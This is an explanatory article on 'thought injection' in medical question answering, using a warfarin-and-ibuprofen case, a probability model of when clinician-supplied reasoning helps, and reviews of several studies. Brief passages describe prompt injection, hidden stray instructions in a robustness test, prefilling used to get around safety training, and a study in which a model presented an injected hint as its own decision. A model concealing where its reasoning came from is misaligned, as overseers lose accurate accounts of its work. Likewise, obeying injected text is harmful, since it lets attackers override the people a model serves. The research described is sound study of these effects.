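# Thought injection in medical question answering: supplying a language model with an expert's reasoning

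## What thought injection is and where the name comes from

Thought injection means inserting reasoning into the text a language model works from, so that its answer continues from reasoning it did not produce for that question. In medical question answering, a clinician would usually write this reasoning, explaining how the facts of a case lead to a recommendation and why each step holds. The model then only has to turn the reasoning into a reply, which will ideally rest on expert judgement and still read like conversation.

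The name "thought injection" dates from 2024 and comes from business software. Researchers have since used it for other things. Knowing roughly how a language model writes makes both the practice and the confusion over its name easier to understand.

### How a language model writes an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a number (*Large Language Models in Surgery*, 2026). From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. A token averages about 0.8 of a word (Jin, Wan and colleagues, *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine*, 2024), so a 100-word reply takes roughly 125 of these rounds.

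A model's context is everything it works from at a given moment, including the part of its reply it has already written. An opening such as "Yes, that should be fine" is therefore part of the context for every sentence after it. The prompt is the part of the context that people supply. In a chat service, it usually contains the user's question and a system message, which holds standing instructions that the company or hospital running the service puts before the conversation. Users normally do not see the system message, which might set the tone, rule out certain subjects or limit the length of replies.

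Models acquire their medical knowledge mostly in pretraining, when they learn to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. A model can therefore become very good at writing what looks like a medical answer without a matching guarantee that the answer is right. The resulting failure is usually called hallucination, meaning plausible output that is false or that the available information does not support. For example, a chatbot that reports a blood result missing from the patient's record has hallucinated, even if the number happens to be correct.

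### A patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for knee pain. The standard advice is not to, unless a doctor has said it is all right. Britain's NHS gives this advice on its patient page *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, last reviewed in April 2022. The US drug regulator, the FDA, publishes a warfarin label, dated June 2026, that lists ibuprofen among the drugs that can raise the risk of bleeding.

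Ibuprofen weakens platelets, the cell fragments that plug a wound, so it can raise her risk of bleeding without changing her INR. Doctors use the INR, a blood test, to adjust the warfarin dose, so a chatbot could easily sound well informed while replying that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm as long as her INR stays in range.

bpacnz, a New Zealand organisation that advises prescribers, made this point about platelets in 2007, and the current label carries the related warning that an INR in the therapeutic range does not eliminate the risk of bleeding. The risk is not a small one. *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, a 2026 review, cites a Danish study of 51,794 patients taking anticoagulants by mouth after a blood clot in a vein. Those who also took ibuprofen or a related painkiller had about twice the rate of gastrointestinal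 bleeding (adjusted hazard ratio 2.24, 95% confidence interval 1.61 to 3.11). The figure covers oral anticoagulants generally and not warfarin alone.

Chatbots have made similar mistakes when tested on warfarin questions. In *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling*, Erkan, Rahman and colleagues (2025) put 40 common patient questions to ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and had four cardiovascular surgeons rate the answers. The surgeons rarely found clearly incorrect or potentially harmful recommendations. They more often marked answers down for oversimplifying or leaving out a critical safety warning. None of the questions was about ibuprofen, and newer models have since replaced both chatbots' models, so the study indicates what kinds of mistakes chatbots make but not how often they make them now.

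Khan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model responses to patient questions*, found something similar in answers they collected in March 2025. Two pharmacists scored ChatGPT-4.5's answer about alcohol and warfarin 5 out of 5 for clarity but 4 for completeness, partly because it didn't explicitly mention the INR. The prompt had asked for 50 to 100 words, which may explain some of the gap. Still, an answer can be free of hallucinations and leave out a fact the patient needs. Supplying an expert's reasoning is meant to prevent such omissions as well as hallucinations.

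### What a clinician would supply

A reasoning chain is an ordered list of steps that leads from the facts of a question to a conclusion. A rationale is the stated reason why a step, or the conclusion, is right. For the patient with the sore knee, a pharmacist might write this chain:

1. Warfarin reduces the body's production of clotting factors, so any bleed is harder to stop.
2. Ibuprofen weakens platelets and can irritate the stomach lining, so it makes bleeding more likely by a separate route.
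3. A normal INR is no reassurance here, because the test responds to clotting factors and not to platelets.
4. She should therefore avoid ibuprofen unless her doctor has agreed to it. Paracetamol, at the lowest dose that controls the pain, is the usual alternative, and if she still hurts after three or four days she should speak to a pharmacist or doctor.

The second step follows the plain-language account in Patient.info's *Can I take Warfarin and Ibuprofen together?*, and the last step follows NHS advice. A careful pharmacist would add the NHS caution that taking more than four 500 mg tablets of paracetamol a day for longer than a few days may itself slow clotting.

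Such a chain is valuable mostly for its reasons. Without them, only "avoid ibuprofen, try paracetamol" is left. That advice is correct, but it doesn't help the model answer the patient's likely next message, that her INR was fine last week.

### The PrecAIse paper

The name comes from *Domain Adaptable Prescriptive AI Agent for Enterprise* (Orderique, Sun and Greenewald, 2024), a report from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab dated 31 July 2024. It describes PrecAIse (pronounced "precise"), an assistant that lets sales managers and marketers ask questions about their company's data in ordinary language. The assistant uses statistical tools to analyse the data and a language model to converse with the user. In an earlier version, the hard-coded follow-up replies were repetitive, and the assistant sometimes reported analyses that it had made up.

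In the repair, one small model identifies which statistical tool a user's request calls for, while others extract the values the tool needs. A program then checks whether anything is missing. Depending on what it finds, it writes a short line labelled "SYSTEM" and inserts it between the user's message and the assistant's reply. If a user asks to optimise a strategy without giving a budget, the line instructs the model to respond but to ask for the budget. If the tool has already run, the line contains the result and an instruction to report it: "Say nothing else and do not make up anything." In a demonstration on a bank's telemarketing data, the tool put the current conversion rate at 8.39 per cent. With a figure like that in the inserted line, the model only has to write a sentence reporting it.

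Orderique and his co-authors called this "thought injection" and presented it as a variation on prompt injection, which normally means overriding a model's instructions with text slipped into its prompt. They also likened it to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its own reasoning before it answers, though in PrecAIse software writes one of the reasoning steps.

"Thought" overstates what the software writes. The inserted line is a command, sometimes with a result in it, and gives no rationale. It corresponds to the fourth step of the warfarin chain without the first three. Only the division of labour carries over to medicine, with the language model wording content that comes from another source.

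There is little evidence that it helped. Members of the team judged the conversations themselves by comparing samples from before and after the changes, and they reported no hallucination rate. The paper's firm numbers are for a different component, the small model that chooses the tool, which after tuning classified 226 of 238 test requests correctly, against about 150 when it worked from examples in its prompt. The team had also switched to a different chat model, rewritten the system message and given the assistant a memory of the last two exchanges, so the improvement in the samples has several possible causes. Orderique and colleagues nonetheless concluded that techniques like this one prove hallucination can be controlled in professional settings, which a handful of sample conversations can't establish. The setting also suited the technique, because a program can compute a conversion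 rate. A program in PrecAIse's position could not compute whether this patient should take ibuprofen, so a person or another source of medical judgement has to supply the answer and the reasons for it.

### Later papers that use the same name

From 2025 the name appears in research on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long thinking passage before they reply. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used "thought injection" to mean inserting text into that passage and leaving the passage open, so that the model continues thinking from there. Writing the opening of a model's output for it is known as prefilling. They deliberately inserted useless or wrong thoughts to test whether the models would recover.

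Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, introduced their own method called "Thought Injection", which also inserts text into the thinking passage. In a small case study, they put the same hint, to leave Lincoln out of a list, in different places. The model attributed the omission to the user's wishes when the hint was in the user's prompt, but wrote "I should avoid Lincoln", as though the decision were its own, when the hint was in the thinking passage. "Thought" describes this method better than it does PrecAIse, because the inserted text sits where the model's own reasoning would be. Both groups inserted text to study how models behave, not to supply them with an expert's good reasoning.

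The phrase is also used in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), where "injected thoughts" are patterns that an experimenter adds directly to a model's internal activity, unlike the text a clinician types into a prompt. The experimenter then asks the model whether it detects one.

### Where the boundaries lie

Given these uses, the most workable definition depends on who wrote the reasoning. In thought injection, the answering model continues from reasoning written by a clinician, a program or another model. This text can sit in the system message, beside the user's question or inside the thinking passage. It may concern the patient being asked about, or it may be less direct, such as a worked example about someone else or a fixed list of steps to fill in.

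The simplest form of chain-of-thought prompting is not thought injection, because the model writes the reasoning itself. Jin and colleagues describe this form as adding "Let's think step-by-step" to the end of a question. In 2024 they recommended chain-of-thought prompting to clinicians as the default, mainly because written reasoning makes an answer easier to check. But if the model writes early on that a normal INR means ibuprofen is safe, its conclusion will be based on that mistake.

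Retrieval-augmented generation uses a search engine to find relevant documents and adds passages from them to the prompt. This supplies outside facts but generally leaves the inference to the model. For the warfarin question, a search might return the FDA label, which lists ibuprofen in one section and has the warning about a normal INR in another. The model would have to pick out both and connect them, whereas the pharmacist's chain already includes the connection. The distinction isn't sharp, because a search can also return a guideline that includes step-by-step reasoning for its recommendation, and such a passage serves much the same purpose as a chain.

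Thought injection is also easy to confuse with "knowledge injection", which Germani and Spitale (2026) recommend in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*. By this they mean grounding the output in information from outside the model instead of treating the model as the authority. In one of their examples, a physician provides the current evidence on a treatment, with its benefits, risks and uncertainties, and asks the model to explain it in language that patients can follow. This is close to the pharmacist's case, but a reasoning chain continues to a decision about what the particular patient should do, which evidence on benefits and risks can leave open.

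An instruction such as "do not make things up" contains no reasoning, but it may still be worth including. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that researchers there found that a simple warning in the prompt meaningfully reduced the risk of chatbots repeating and elaborating on false medical details. However, a warning cannot supply a missing fact. If a model has not connected ibuprofen with platelets, telling it to be truthful will not help it make that connection. PrecAIse used both a warning and an injected thought. Its system message already included "Do not make up information", and the injected line added the actual result.

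Medical researchers mostly use other names for thought injection. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, a 2025 article, sorts prompts into types such as zero-shot (the question alone), few-shot (the question with a few examples), chain-of-thought and role-playing. Several of these types can include expert reasoning. Jin and colleagues explain few-shot prompting using the task of matching patients to clinical trials, and each example shown to the model contains a rationale as well as a verdict on eligibility. If a physician wrote those rationales, the prompt injects a physician's reasoning, even though it is classed as "few-shot learning". The term "chain-of-thought" is just as ambiguous in a medical paper, because the model may have generated the reasoning itself or imitated reasoning that doctors wrote, and readers can tell which only from the study's description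 of its prompts.

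## How supplied reasoning constrains the answer

A supplied chain of reasoning affects the answer the same way any other text in the context does, by changing the probability of each word that follows. Nothing in the model checks the finished reply against the chain, so the chain can make a wrong answer very unlikely but can't rule one out. The chain's effect depends first on what the pharmacist puts in it.

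### A full prompt for the warfarin question

A usable prompt needs the patient's details and an instruction as well as the pharmacist's steps. The version below uses an invented patient and gives the reason for each step.

> Facts: The patient is 67 and takes warfarin for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Her INR was 2.4 last week, and her target range is 2.0 to 3.0. She takes no other medicines and has no liver disease. Her knee has hurt for two days. She asks whether she can take ibuprofen for it.
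>
> Reasoning:
>
> 1. Ibuprofen would make her more likely to bleed, because it weakens platelets and can irritate the stomach and gut, and warfarin already slows her clotting.
> 2. The INR responds to clotting factors, not to platelets, so her INR of 2.4 does not make ibuprofen safe.
> 3. Naproxen, diclofenac and aspirin are not safe substitutes, because they also affect platelets and the stomach, and at 67 she is already more prone to stomach bleeding.
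> 4. She should take none of these drugs unless her doctor agrees. She can take paracetamol at the lowest dose that controls the pain, because it does not affect platelets or make the stomach bleed. However, more than four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours, for longer than a few days, may slow her clotting. She should speak to a pharmacist or doctor if her knee still hurts after three or four days.
> 5. Warfarin can cause serious bleeding even without ibuprofen, so she should get urgent help if she has blood in her urine or stools, has unexplained bruising or nosebleeds, coughs up or vomits blood, or has a sudden bad headache with confusion.
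>
> Instruction: Answer the patient from the facts and reasoning above, in plain language. Do not add any medicine, dose or reassurance that they do not support. If her question depends on something missing here, say so and refer her to her pharmacist.

The medical content agrees with published guidance. SDCEP's *Bleeding tendencies*, prescribing advice for dentists in Scotland, gives both of the mechanisms used in step 1 and the reason used in step 4 for preferring paracetamol. The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label* warns that stomach bleeding is more likely in people who are 60 or older or who take a blood thinner. The paracetamol limits come from the NHS, as do the bleeding signs, which are listed in *Warfarin* (last reviewed in February 2026). It tells patients with any of these signs to call NHS 111.

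The current US label, RemedyRepack's *Warfarin Sodium tablets* (2026), tells doctors to closely monitor anyone who takes warfarin with ibuprofen, which is slightly less strict than the NHS advice to patients. The wording "unless her doctor agrees" is consistent with both.

### What each part rules out

Step 1 makes the model unlikely to open its reply with "Yes", since that would contradict text only a few lines earlier. Step 2 is meant to stop the model from offering the patient's normal INR as reassurance, which it could do if it had only the facts. Without the facts, the model would have to guess her INR or answer for warfarin patients in general.

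Step 3 prevents the subtler mistake of steering her from ibuprofen to naproxen, which could be worse. The European Society of Cardiology's *Risk of internal bleeding doubles when people on anticoagulants take NSAID painkillers* gives Danish figures showing that, compared with an anticoagulant alone, the risk of a bleed was 1.79 times higher with ibuprofen, 3.3 times with diclofenac and 4.1 times with naproxen. The pattern was similar across the anticoagulants in the study, which included warfarin.

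Step 4 stops the model from refusing ibuprofen and leaving her with nothing for the pain. Step 5 stops it from leaving out the safety warning, the kind of omission that surgeons marked down in chatbots' answers about warfarin.

The reasons matter more once she replies. Suppose she asks whether taking ibuprofen with food would make it safe. No step mentions food, but the reason in step 1 covers both the stomach and platelets, and food could at best help with the stomach. A model with that reason in its context has the information it needs to explain that the effect on platelets is still a problem. If she asks about ibuprofen gel, the steps don't provide an answer. The model should then refer her to the pharmacist, provided it follows the instruction to do so.

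### How often the author has to be right

The same prompt would constrain the model just as tightly if the supplied chain of reasoning were wrong. A simple probability calculation shows when supplied reasoning is useful.

Let *q* be the question with its facts, *r* a reasoning chain and *y* an answer. A reasoning model writes *r* from *q*, and then writes *y* from *q* and *r* together. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes the process this way, token by token. The probability of a particular answer is then:

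$$p(y \mid q) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid q)\, p(y \mid q, r)$$

The probability that the model answers *y* is the average of the chance that each possible chain of reasoning leads to *y*, weighted by how likely the model is to write that chain. Each run follows a single chain, so the averaging appears only over many runs. This is one reason a patient who asks the same question twice can get two different answers.

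When the pharmacist supplies a chain, *r\**, the sum disappears:

$$p(y \mid q, r^{*})$$

The model no longer picks the path, and chance enters only between the chain and the reply.

In an invented example, a model working alone finds a sound reasoning path 70% of the time and answers correctly in 95% of those cases. On a faulty path it still answers correctly 20% of the time, by luck or by correcting itself. Its overall accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 72.5%.

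If an author supplies chains that are sound with probability *c*, the model scores 0.95*c* + 0.20(1 − *c*). This equals 72.5% when *c* is 0.70, exactly the rate at which the model finds a sound path by itself. The match is no accident. Write *a* for the model's accuracy on a sound path, *b* for its accuracy on a faulty one and *s* for how often it finds a sound path alone. The gain from supplying chains is:

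$$(a - b)(c - s)$$

The first bracket determines the size of the effect. If sound reasoning paths lead to better answers than faulty ones, the second bracket determines whether the effect is a gain or a loss.

So supplied reasoning helps only where its author is sound more often than the model. A pharmacist might be sound much more often than the model on drug interactions, but less often on rare genetic diseases. As models improve, an author must be sound more often to help them. An author who is sound 80% of the time adds 7.5 percentage points to the model above, but subtracts 7.5 points from a model that finds a sound path 90% of the time.

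Models don't always follow the reasoning they receive. If the model follows the chain with probability *h* and otherwise reasons as though the chain weren't there, the gain becomes 0.75*h*(*c* − 0.70), which is closer to zero but still changes sign at *c* = 0.70.

| Chance that the supplied chain is sound | Score if the model always follows it | Score if the model follows it 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
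| 50% | 57.5% | 63.5% |
| 70% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 86.0% |

The break-even point stays the same only if the model ignores sound and faulty chains equally often. A model that followed 80% of sound chains and 40% of faulty ones would break even with an author who was sound about 54% of the time, so a less reliable author would be enough. If those two rates were swapped, the author would need to be sound about 82% of the time. Relying on the first kind of model would be rash, because Yang and colleagues found that models often identified an unhelpful thought when asked about it, but continued from the same thought when it appeared in their own thinking.

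### Whether a borrowed chain works like the model's own

The calculation also assumes that a sound chain leads to the right answer 95% of the time, whoever wrote it. If sound borrowed chains did so only 85% of the time, the author's reasoning would have to be sound about 81% of the time to avoid lowering the score. If that 85% fell below 72.5%, even an author whose reasoning was always sound would lower the score.

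Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave four weaker models the reasoning that three stronger models had written for the same problems. With the complete chain of reasoning, the weaker models were almost as accurate as the stronger ones. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on competition mathematics, 0.46 on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and 3.63 on logic puzzles. One of the weaker models had solved only about 10% of the logic puzzles by itself.

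Much of the weaker models' success in mathematics came from copying the answer in the supplied chain. Cheng and colleagues revealed each chain a tenth at a time and made the weaker model answer at every stage without further reasoning. On 94.5% of the mathematics problems that both models eventually got right, the weaker model first answered correctly only after the chain had stated the answer. On the knowledge test, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the chain gave the answer, which suggests that the weaker models were relying partly on what they already knew.

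Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, got much worse results from incomplete chains. They chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight tries, and began that model's thinking with the opening part of a stronger model's correct reasoning. On the mathematics problems that were too hard for all ten models in this test, no model solved more than 9.2% with this help. Some of the openings already contained the right answer, but models sometimes rejected it and followed a wrong line of reasoning.

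These results can be reconciled because the studies used different problems and different parts of the reasoning. Li and Goyal picked problems beyond each model's reach and withheld the end of the reasoning, while Cheng and colleagues used a broader mix and found that partial chains helped when the weaker model could continue the reasoning. The practical lesson for the pharmacist is to supply the whole chain. Steps 1 and 2 alone would leave the model to work out the recommendation, whereas step 4 states it, so the patient gets the right advice even if the model only copies that step. However, both studies used fairly small open models, and neither tested conversations with patients.

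Exact wording may matter less than completeness. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that randomly deleting 30% of the tokens in a reasoning passage lowered the pass rate by less than two percentage points. But reasoning models write long, repetitive passages, so much of the text is expendable. A five-step chain has little redundancy, and deleting "not" from step 2 would turn that step into the mistake it is meant to prevent.

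### When the author and the model make the same mistakes

An author and the model may also get the same questions wrong. This is plausible in medicine because models learn from text that people wrote, including people who thought a normal INR was conclusive.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the model reasons soundly on 70 and the author writes sound chains for 80. If the author's 20 faulty chains all fall among the 30 questions on which the model's own reasoning is faulty, supplying the chains repairs the reasoning on ten questions and spoils it on none. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the chains repair 24 questions and spoil 14. Either way, the number of soundly reasoned questions rises by ten, so under the simple formula the overlap does not affect the average score.

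Mistakes are much harder to catch when the author's and the model's errors overlap. If their errors are unrelated, at least one of the two reasons soundly on 94 of the 100 questions, and a disagreement between them would often alert a reviewer to a faulty chain. If their errors overlap fully, that number drops to 80. A model that rejected one of the author's faulty chains would then fall back on faulty reasoning of its own, and where both had made the same mistake, the reviewer would see no disagreement.

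### Where to put the chain

The pharmacist's chain could go in several places. In the system message, it stays available throughout the conversation, which suits reasoning that applies to every patient on warfarin. But if the chain is about one patient's INR, software would have to rewrite the message for her. Putting the chain in the user's turn requires no special access, but makes it look as if the patient wrote it. A medical chatbot could then attribute the explanation to the patient, who has never seen it, as happened with the hint in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

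Orderique and colleagues put their injected line immediately before the reply and reported no comparison with other positions. Prefilling goes further by placing the chain of reasoning in the thinking passage itself.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* provides the best evidence on whether position matters, although it used short instructions and not expert reasoning. In one test, models had to ignore a stray instruction hidden in the material they were working on. R1-Qwen-32B did so 34.8% of the time with no reminder, 46.2% with a reminder in the prompt, 50.2% with one at the start of its thinking and 66.4% with both. But QwQ-32B did better with the reminder in the prompt than in its thinking (36.2% against 31.4%), and R1-Qwen-14B scored 38.4% either way. Using both worked best for all four models tested, so it may be worth stating the pharmacist's main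 conclusion in both places.

In a test of whether R1-Qwen-32B would refuse harmful requests, injecting a sentence at the start of the model's thinking worked better than injecting it in the middle or near the end, perhaps because a model is harder to redirect once it has reasoned for a while. Whether the sentence used "I" or "you" made little difference. A longer set of safety instructions made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. A long chain of reasoning full of warnings might similarly make a medical chatbot reluctant to say that paracetamol is fine to take.

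Li and Goyal found that misleading text did the most damage at the very start of the thinking passage, before the model had restated the question. When they kept the model's own first paragraph and inserted the misleading text after it, most models recovered noticeably more often. A prefilled chain could easily begin with the patient's question and the facts, although their experiment doesn't show that sound reasoning benefits from the same arrangement.

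Even one word in the output can have a large effect. In *Well, Keep Thinking*, Jin, Yeom and colleagues (2025) inserted "Well" when a model looked likely to stop writing, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems rose from 15.56% to 50.56%. The gain probably came largely from getting the model to answer at all, since "Well" contains no reasoning and more than half of the model's wrong answers on a similar set of problems had been blank.

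Anyone who prefills a chain must also decide whether to close the thinking passage after it. If the passage is closed, the model answers from the pharmacist's five steps unchanged. If it is left open, the model can continue reasoning and perhaps identify a step that doesn't fit the patient, but it can also reject good advice. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, complete chains worked well both ways, so closing the passage may do little harm when a pharmacist has checked the chain.

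As of 2025, most companies selling closed models did not let customers write in the thinking passage, partly because attackers could use the same access to get around safety training. Prefilled thinking is therefore mainly an option for hospitals that run an open model themselves.

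## Three ways to supply expert reasoning: worked examples, templates and case-specific chains

The pharmacist's warfarin steps are a case-specific chain, meaning reasoning about the exact question the patient asked. The pharmacist could also supply expertise less directly, through worked examples or a reasoning template. A worked example shows the model a different question with its reasoning and answer. A template lists steps for the model to fill in, such as checking how each drug affects bleeding. The same examples or template can serve thousands of patients, but the model has to reason about each patient itself.

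### Worked examples

An expert solves a few typical questions in writing, and software places the solutions ahead of each new question. For warfarin, one invented example might read:

> Question: A 58-year-old man takes warfarin after a clot in his leg. His INR is in range. Can he take naproxen for back pain?
>
> Reasoning: Warfarin slows his clotting. Naproxen weakens platelets and can irritate the stomach, so it makes bleeding more likely by a separate route. The INR does not measure platelet function, so an in-range result does not make naproxen safe.
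>
> Answer: He should not take naproxen unless his doctor agrees. Paracetamol is the usual alternative.

The question about ibuprofen and the sore knee would come next, with the reasoning left blank. The model has to apply the argument about naproxen to ibuprofen, which acts like it. That step is easy, but some warfarin questions are less like the example. Some antibiotics, for instance, raise the INR. If the model copied the example's remark about the INR into an answer about one of them, the answer would dismiss the test that could reveal the problem.

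Worked examples therefore constrain the model more loosely than a supplied chain does. If *e* stands for the examples, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *q* is:

$$p(y \mid q, e) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid q, e)\, p(y \mid q, e, r)$$

With worked examples, the model still writes its own reasoning chain *r* each time, so the sum over chains remains, whereas it disappears when the pharmacist supplies the chain. Good examples make sound chains more likely.

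In Google's Med-PaLM project, four clinicians from the US and UK helped choose the examples and write the prompts for Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose model (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023, *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*). The prompts typically contained five examples for questions from the public, but three or fewer when each question came with a research abstract, because the abstracts took up space. The team and the clinicians also wrote prompts in which every example showed its reasoning step by step.

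On three multiple-choice tests, Flan-PaLM did no better when its examples included reasoning than when they gave only questions and answers. Singhal and colleagues suggested that many lines of reasoning can lead to an answer, and that the one the model writes may not be the best. They then had the model write 11 chains for each question and took the most common answer. On MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, this raised the score to 67.6%, an improvement of more than 7% over the plain examples. On PubMedQA, the test with research abstracts, voting lowered the score. The team also tried reasoning examples from outside medicine, and concluded that such examples prime a model to solve a type of problem without adding to its knowledge.

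The Med-PaLM team used clinicians' writing differently. Five clinicians wrote model answers to questions from the public and discarded the questions they could not answer well. The team used the remaining 65 examples to train a short string of numbers placed before every prompt, and left the rest of Flan-PaLM unchanged. This is a light form of training, so it falls outside thought injection, but the results show how much a few dozen expert answers can change. Other clinicians judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers to agree with scientific consensus, against 61.9% for Flan-PaLM and 92.9% for answers by clinicians. The share of answers that left out important information fell from 47.6% with Flan-PaLM to 15.3% with Med-PaLM.

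Inappropriate or incorrect content appeared in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, compared with 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's and 1.4% of the clinicians'. Singhal and colleagues thought that the training had taught the model to write longer answers, which omit less but have more room for mistakes. Only one clinician rated each answer, so small differences, such as the one between the two models, may be due to chance.

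Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, gained more by combining examples with voting. They gave Codex, an early OpenAI model, five worked examples with explanations, drew 100 answers to each question and kept the most common. Codex scored 60.2% on the US licensing questions, just above the pass mark of 60%, compared with 52.9% without examples. The improvement came from examples and voting together, but the examples probably mattered, since Codex reasoned poorly without them.

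The same researchers also tried telling a model to think "like a medical expert", but this and three other medically worded instructions did not significantly outperform a plain request to think step by step. This result would be expected if an expert's contribution is useful for its content, because telling a model to think like an expert doesn't give it any of that content.

These exam scores are now out of date. The final version of Liévin and colleagues' paper, from September 2023, lists GPT-4 at 86.1% on the same questions. High exam scores have also turned out to be a poor guide to practice. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built a test from real hospital data and found a pronounced gap between models' performance on exams and on the hospital's decisions.

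### Short examples and detailed ones

More recent evidence comes from doctors in fertility treatment and concerns the reasoning itself instead of exam answers. *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) used 200 past cases from a hospital in Chengdu, China. The researchers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each patient's details and the diagnosis and treatment plan that doctors had settled on, then asked it to write the reasoning that led from the details to those decisions.

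The model did this under three conditions. In the first, it had only instructions. In the second, it also had five randomly chosen examples with brief expert reasoning. In the third, it had six examples that doctors picked to cover the main types of treatment, with carefully written reasoning that included every critical step. Two senior doctors scored all 600 pieces of reasoning from 1 to 5 without knowing which condition produced them. GPT-4o also scored them using the same criteria.

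| Examples in the prompt | Doctors: clarity and logic | Doctors: use of key information | Doctors: clinical accuracy | GPT-4o: clinical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | 4.30 | 3.85 | 3.96 |
| Five brief | 4.31 | 4.42 | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Six detailed | 4.56 | 4.66 | 4.18 | 3.98 |

The detailed examples scored significantly higher than either alternative on all three measures. The effect of the brief examples is less clear. Liu and colleagues state in the abstract that the brief examples brought no significant improvement over having no examples, but in the results section they report significant gains in clarity and use of information. Clinical accuracy, which matters most for a patient, barely changed, and the difference was not significant.

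In one case, both partners carried a harmful variant of the same gene and wanted their embryos tested for it. The laboratory has to fertilise the eggs by injecting a single sperm into each, because stray DNA could otherwise contaminate the genetic test. When given no examples or only brief ones, the model reasoned that the man's sperm was normal, so conventional IVF, in which sperm and eggs are mixed in a dish, would be enough. That reasoning is sensible for most couples but was wrong here because of the genetic test. The brief examples all concerned ordinary IVF, so none showed a case in which genetic testing determined the method.

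Coverage cannot fully explain the difference, though. The brief examples closely matched the 140 IVF cases, yet answers to those cases were not significantly better with them than with no examples (3.90 against 3.88 for accuracy), while the detailed set reached 4.20. This suggests that the depth of the reasoning mattered. But the detailed set also had one more example and covered a wider range of cases, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these causes.

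GPT-4o gave nearly everything a 4, with averages between 3.96 and 4.00 across all conditions and measures. A hospital relying on these scores would have concluded that the examples made no difference. A newer model might be a better judge, but anyone using one should first check that it gives higher scores to reasoning that doctors rate highly.

The results are weaker evidence about whether examples lead a model to the right decision, because the model already had the doctors' plan. The study also used only one model, and its two raters worked at the same medical centre. For the pharmacist, it suggests that a worked example should contain the full reasoning, including the step that seems too obvious to write down.

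### Templates that follow a doctor's method

A template contains no solved case. For the warfarin question, the pharmacist might write:

> 1. List every medicine the patient takes or wants to take.
> 2. State how each one affects bleeding.
> 3. State whether the patient's test results measure that effect.
> 4. Make a recommendation, with an alternative if the answer is no.

Step 3 is meant to make the model check whether the INR can show the bleeding risk from ibuprofen. If the model has learned that the INR does not measure platelet function, the template should bring that knowledge out. But a model that has learned that the INR captures every bleeding risk will write that under step 3 and recommend ibuprofen under step 4, and its mistake will look more thorough than it would have without the template.

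In *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (2024), Savage, Nayak and colleagues tested whether models benefit from the reasoning methods that medical schools teach. They took diagnostic questions from MedQA, removed the multiple-choice options, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to use either one of four medical reasoning styles or ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Each prompt included two worked examples in the chosen style, so the study tested the template and examples together.

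One of the two examples described an 80-year-old woman who became breathless and confused shortly after hip surgery and had small red spots on her chest. She had a fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow enters the blood and blocks small vessels.

| Style | How the example reaches the diagnosis | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | Goes through the surgery, the spots and the breathing trouble | 46% | 76% |
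| Intuition | Matches her signs to a familiar pattern | 48% | 77% |
| Analysis | Explains how fat in the blood causes each sign | 40% | 78% |
| Differential diagnosis | Lists six possible causes and uses the spots to choose | 38% | 78% |
| Bayesian inference | Raises the probability of fat embolism with each finding | 42% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 did significantly worse with the templates for analysis and differential diagnosis than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. GPT-4 showed no statistically significant differences between prompts. A template can therefore worsen the performance of a model that is too weak to carry out the steps. While developing the prompts on GPT-3.5, the researchers had already found that it did better when they asked for step-by-step reasoning without specifying the steps. The two models' results are not quite comparable, because GPT-3.5's answers came from voting over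 several attempts and GPT-4's did not.

The Bayesian prompt also shows how hard it is to write a good specimen. Bayesian inference starts with the probability of a disease and updates it according to how much more common each finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. The example goes from 0.05% to 5% because of the red spots, then to 10% because of the confusion and 60% because of the surgery. It never states how common any of these findings is. Working backwards, the first jump requires the spots to be about 105 times as common in patients with a fat embolism as in the others:

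$$\frac{0.05/0.95}{0.0005/0.9995} \approx 105$$

A model that imitates this example learns to write rising percentages without calculating them. The second Bayesian example mistakenly assigns its final 55% to a heart attack after raising the probability of Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart. Nobody knows whether a better prompt would have raised GPT-4's 72%, so the low score is only weak evidence against Bayesian reasoning itself.

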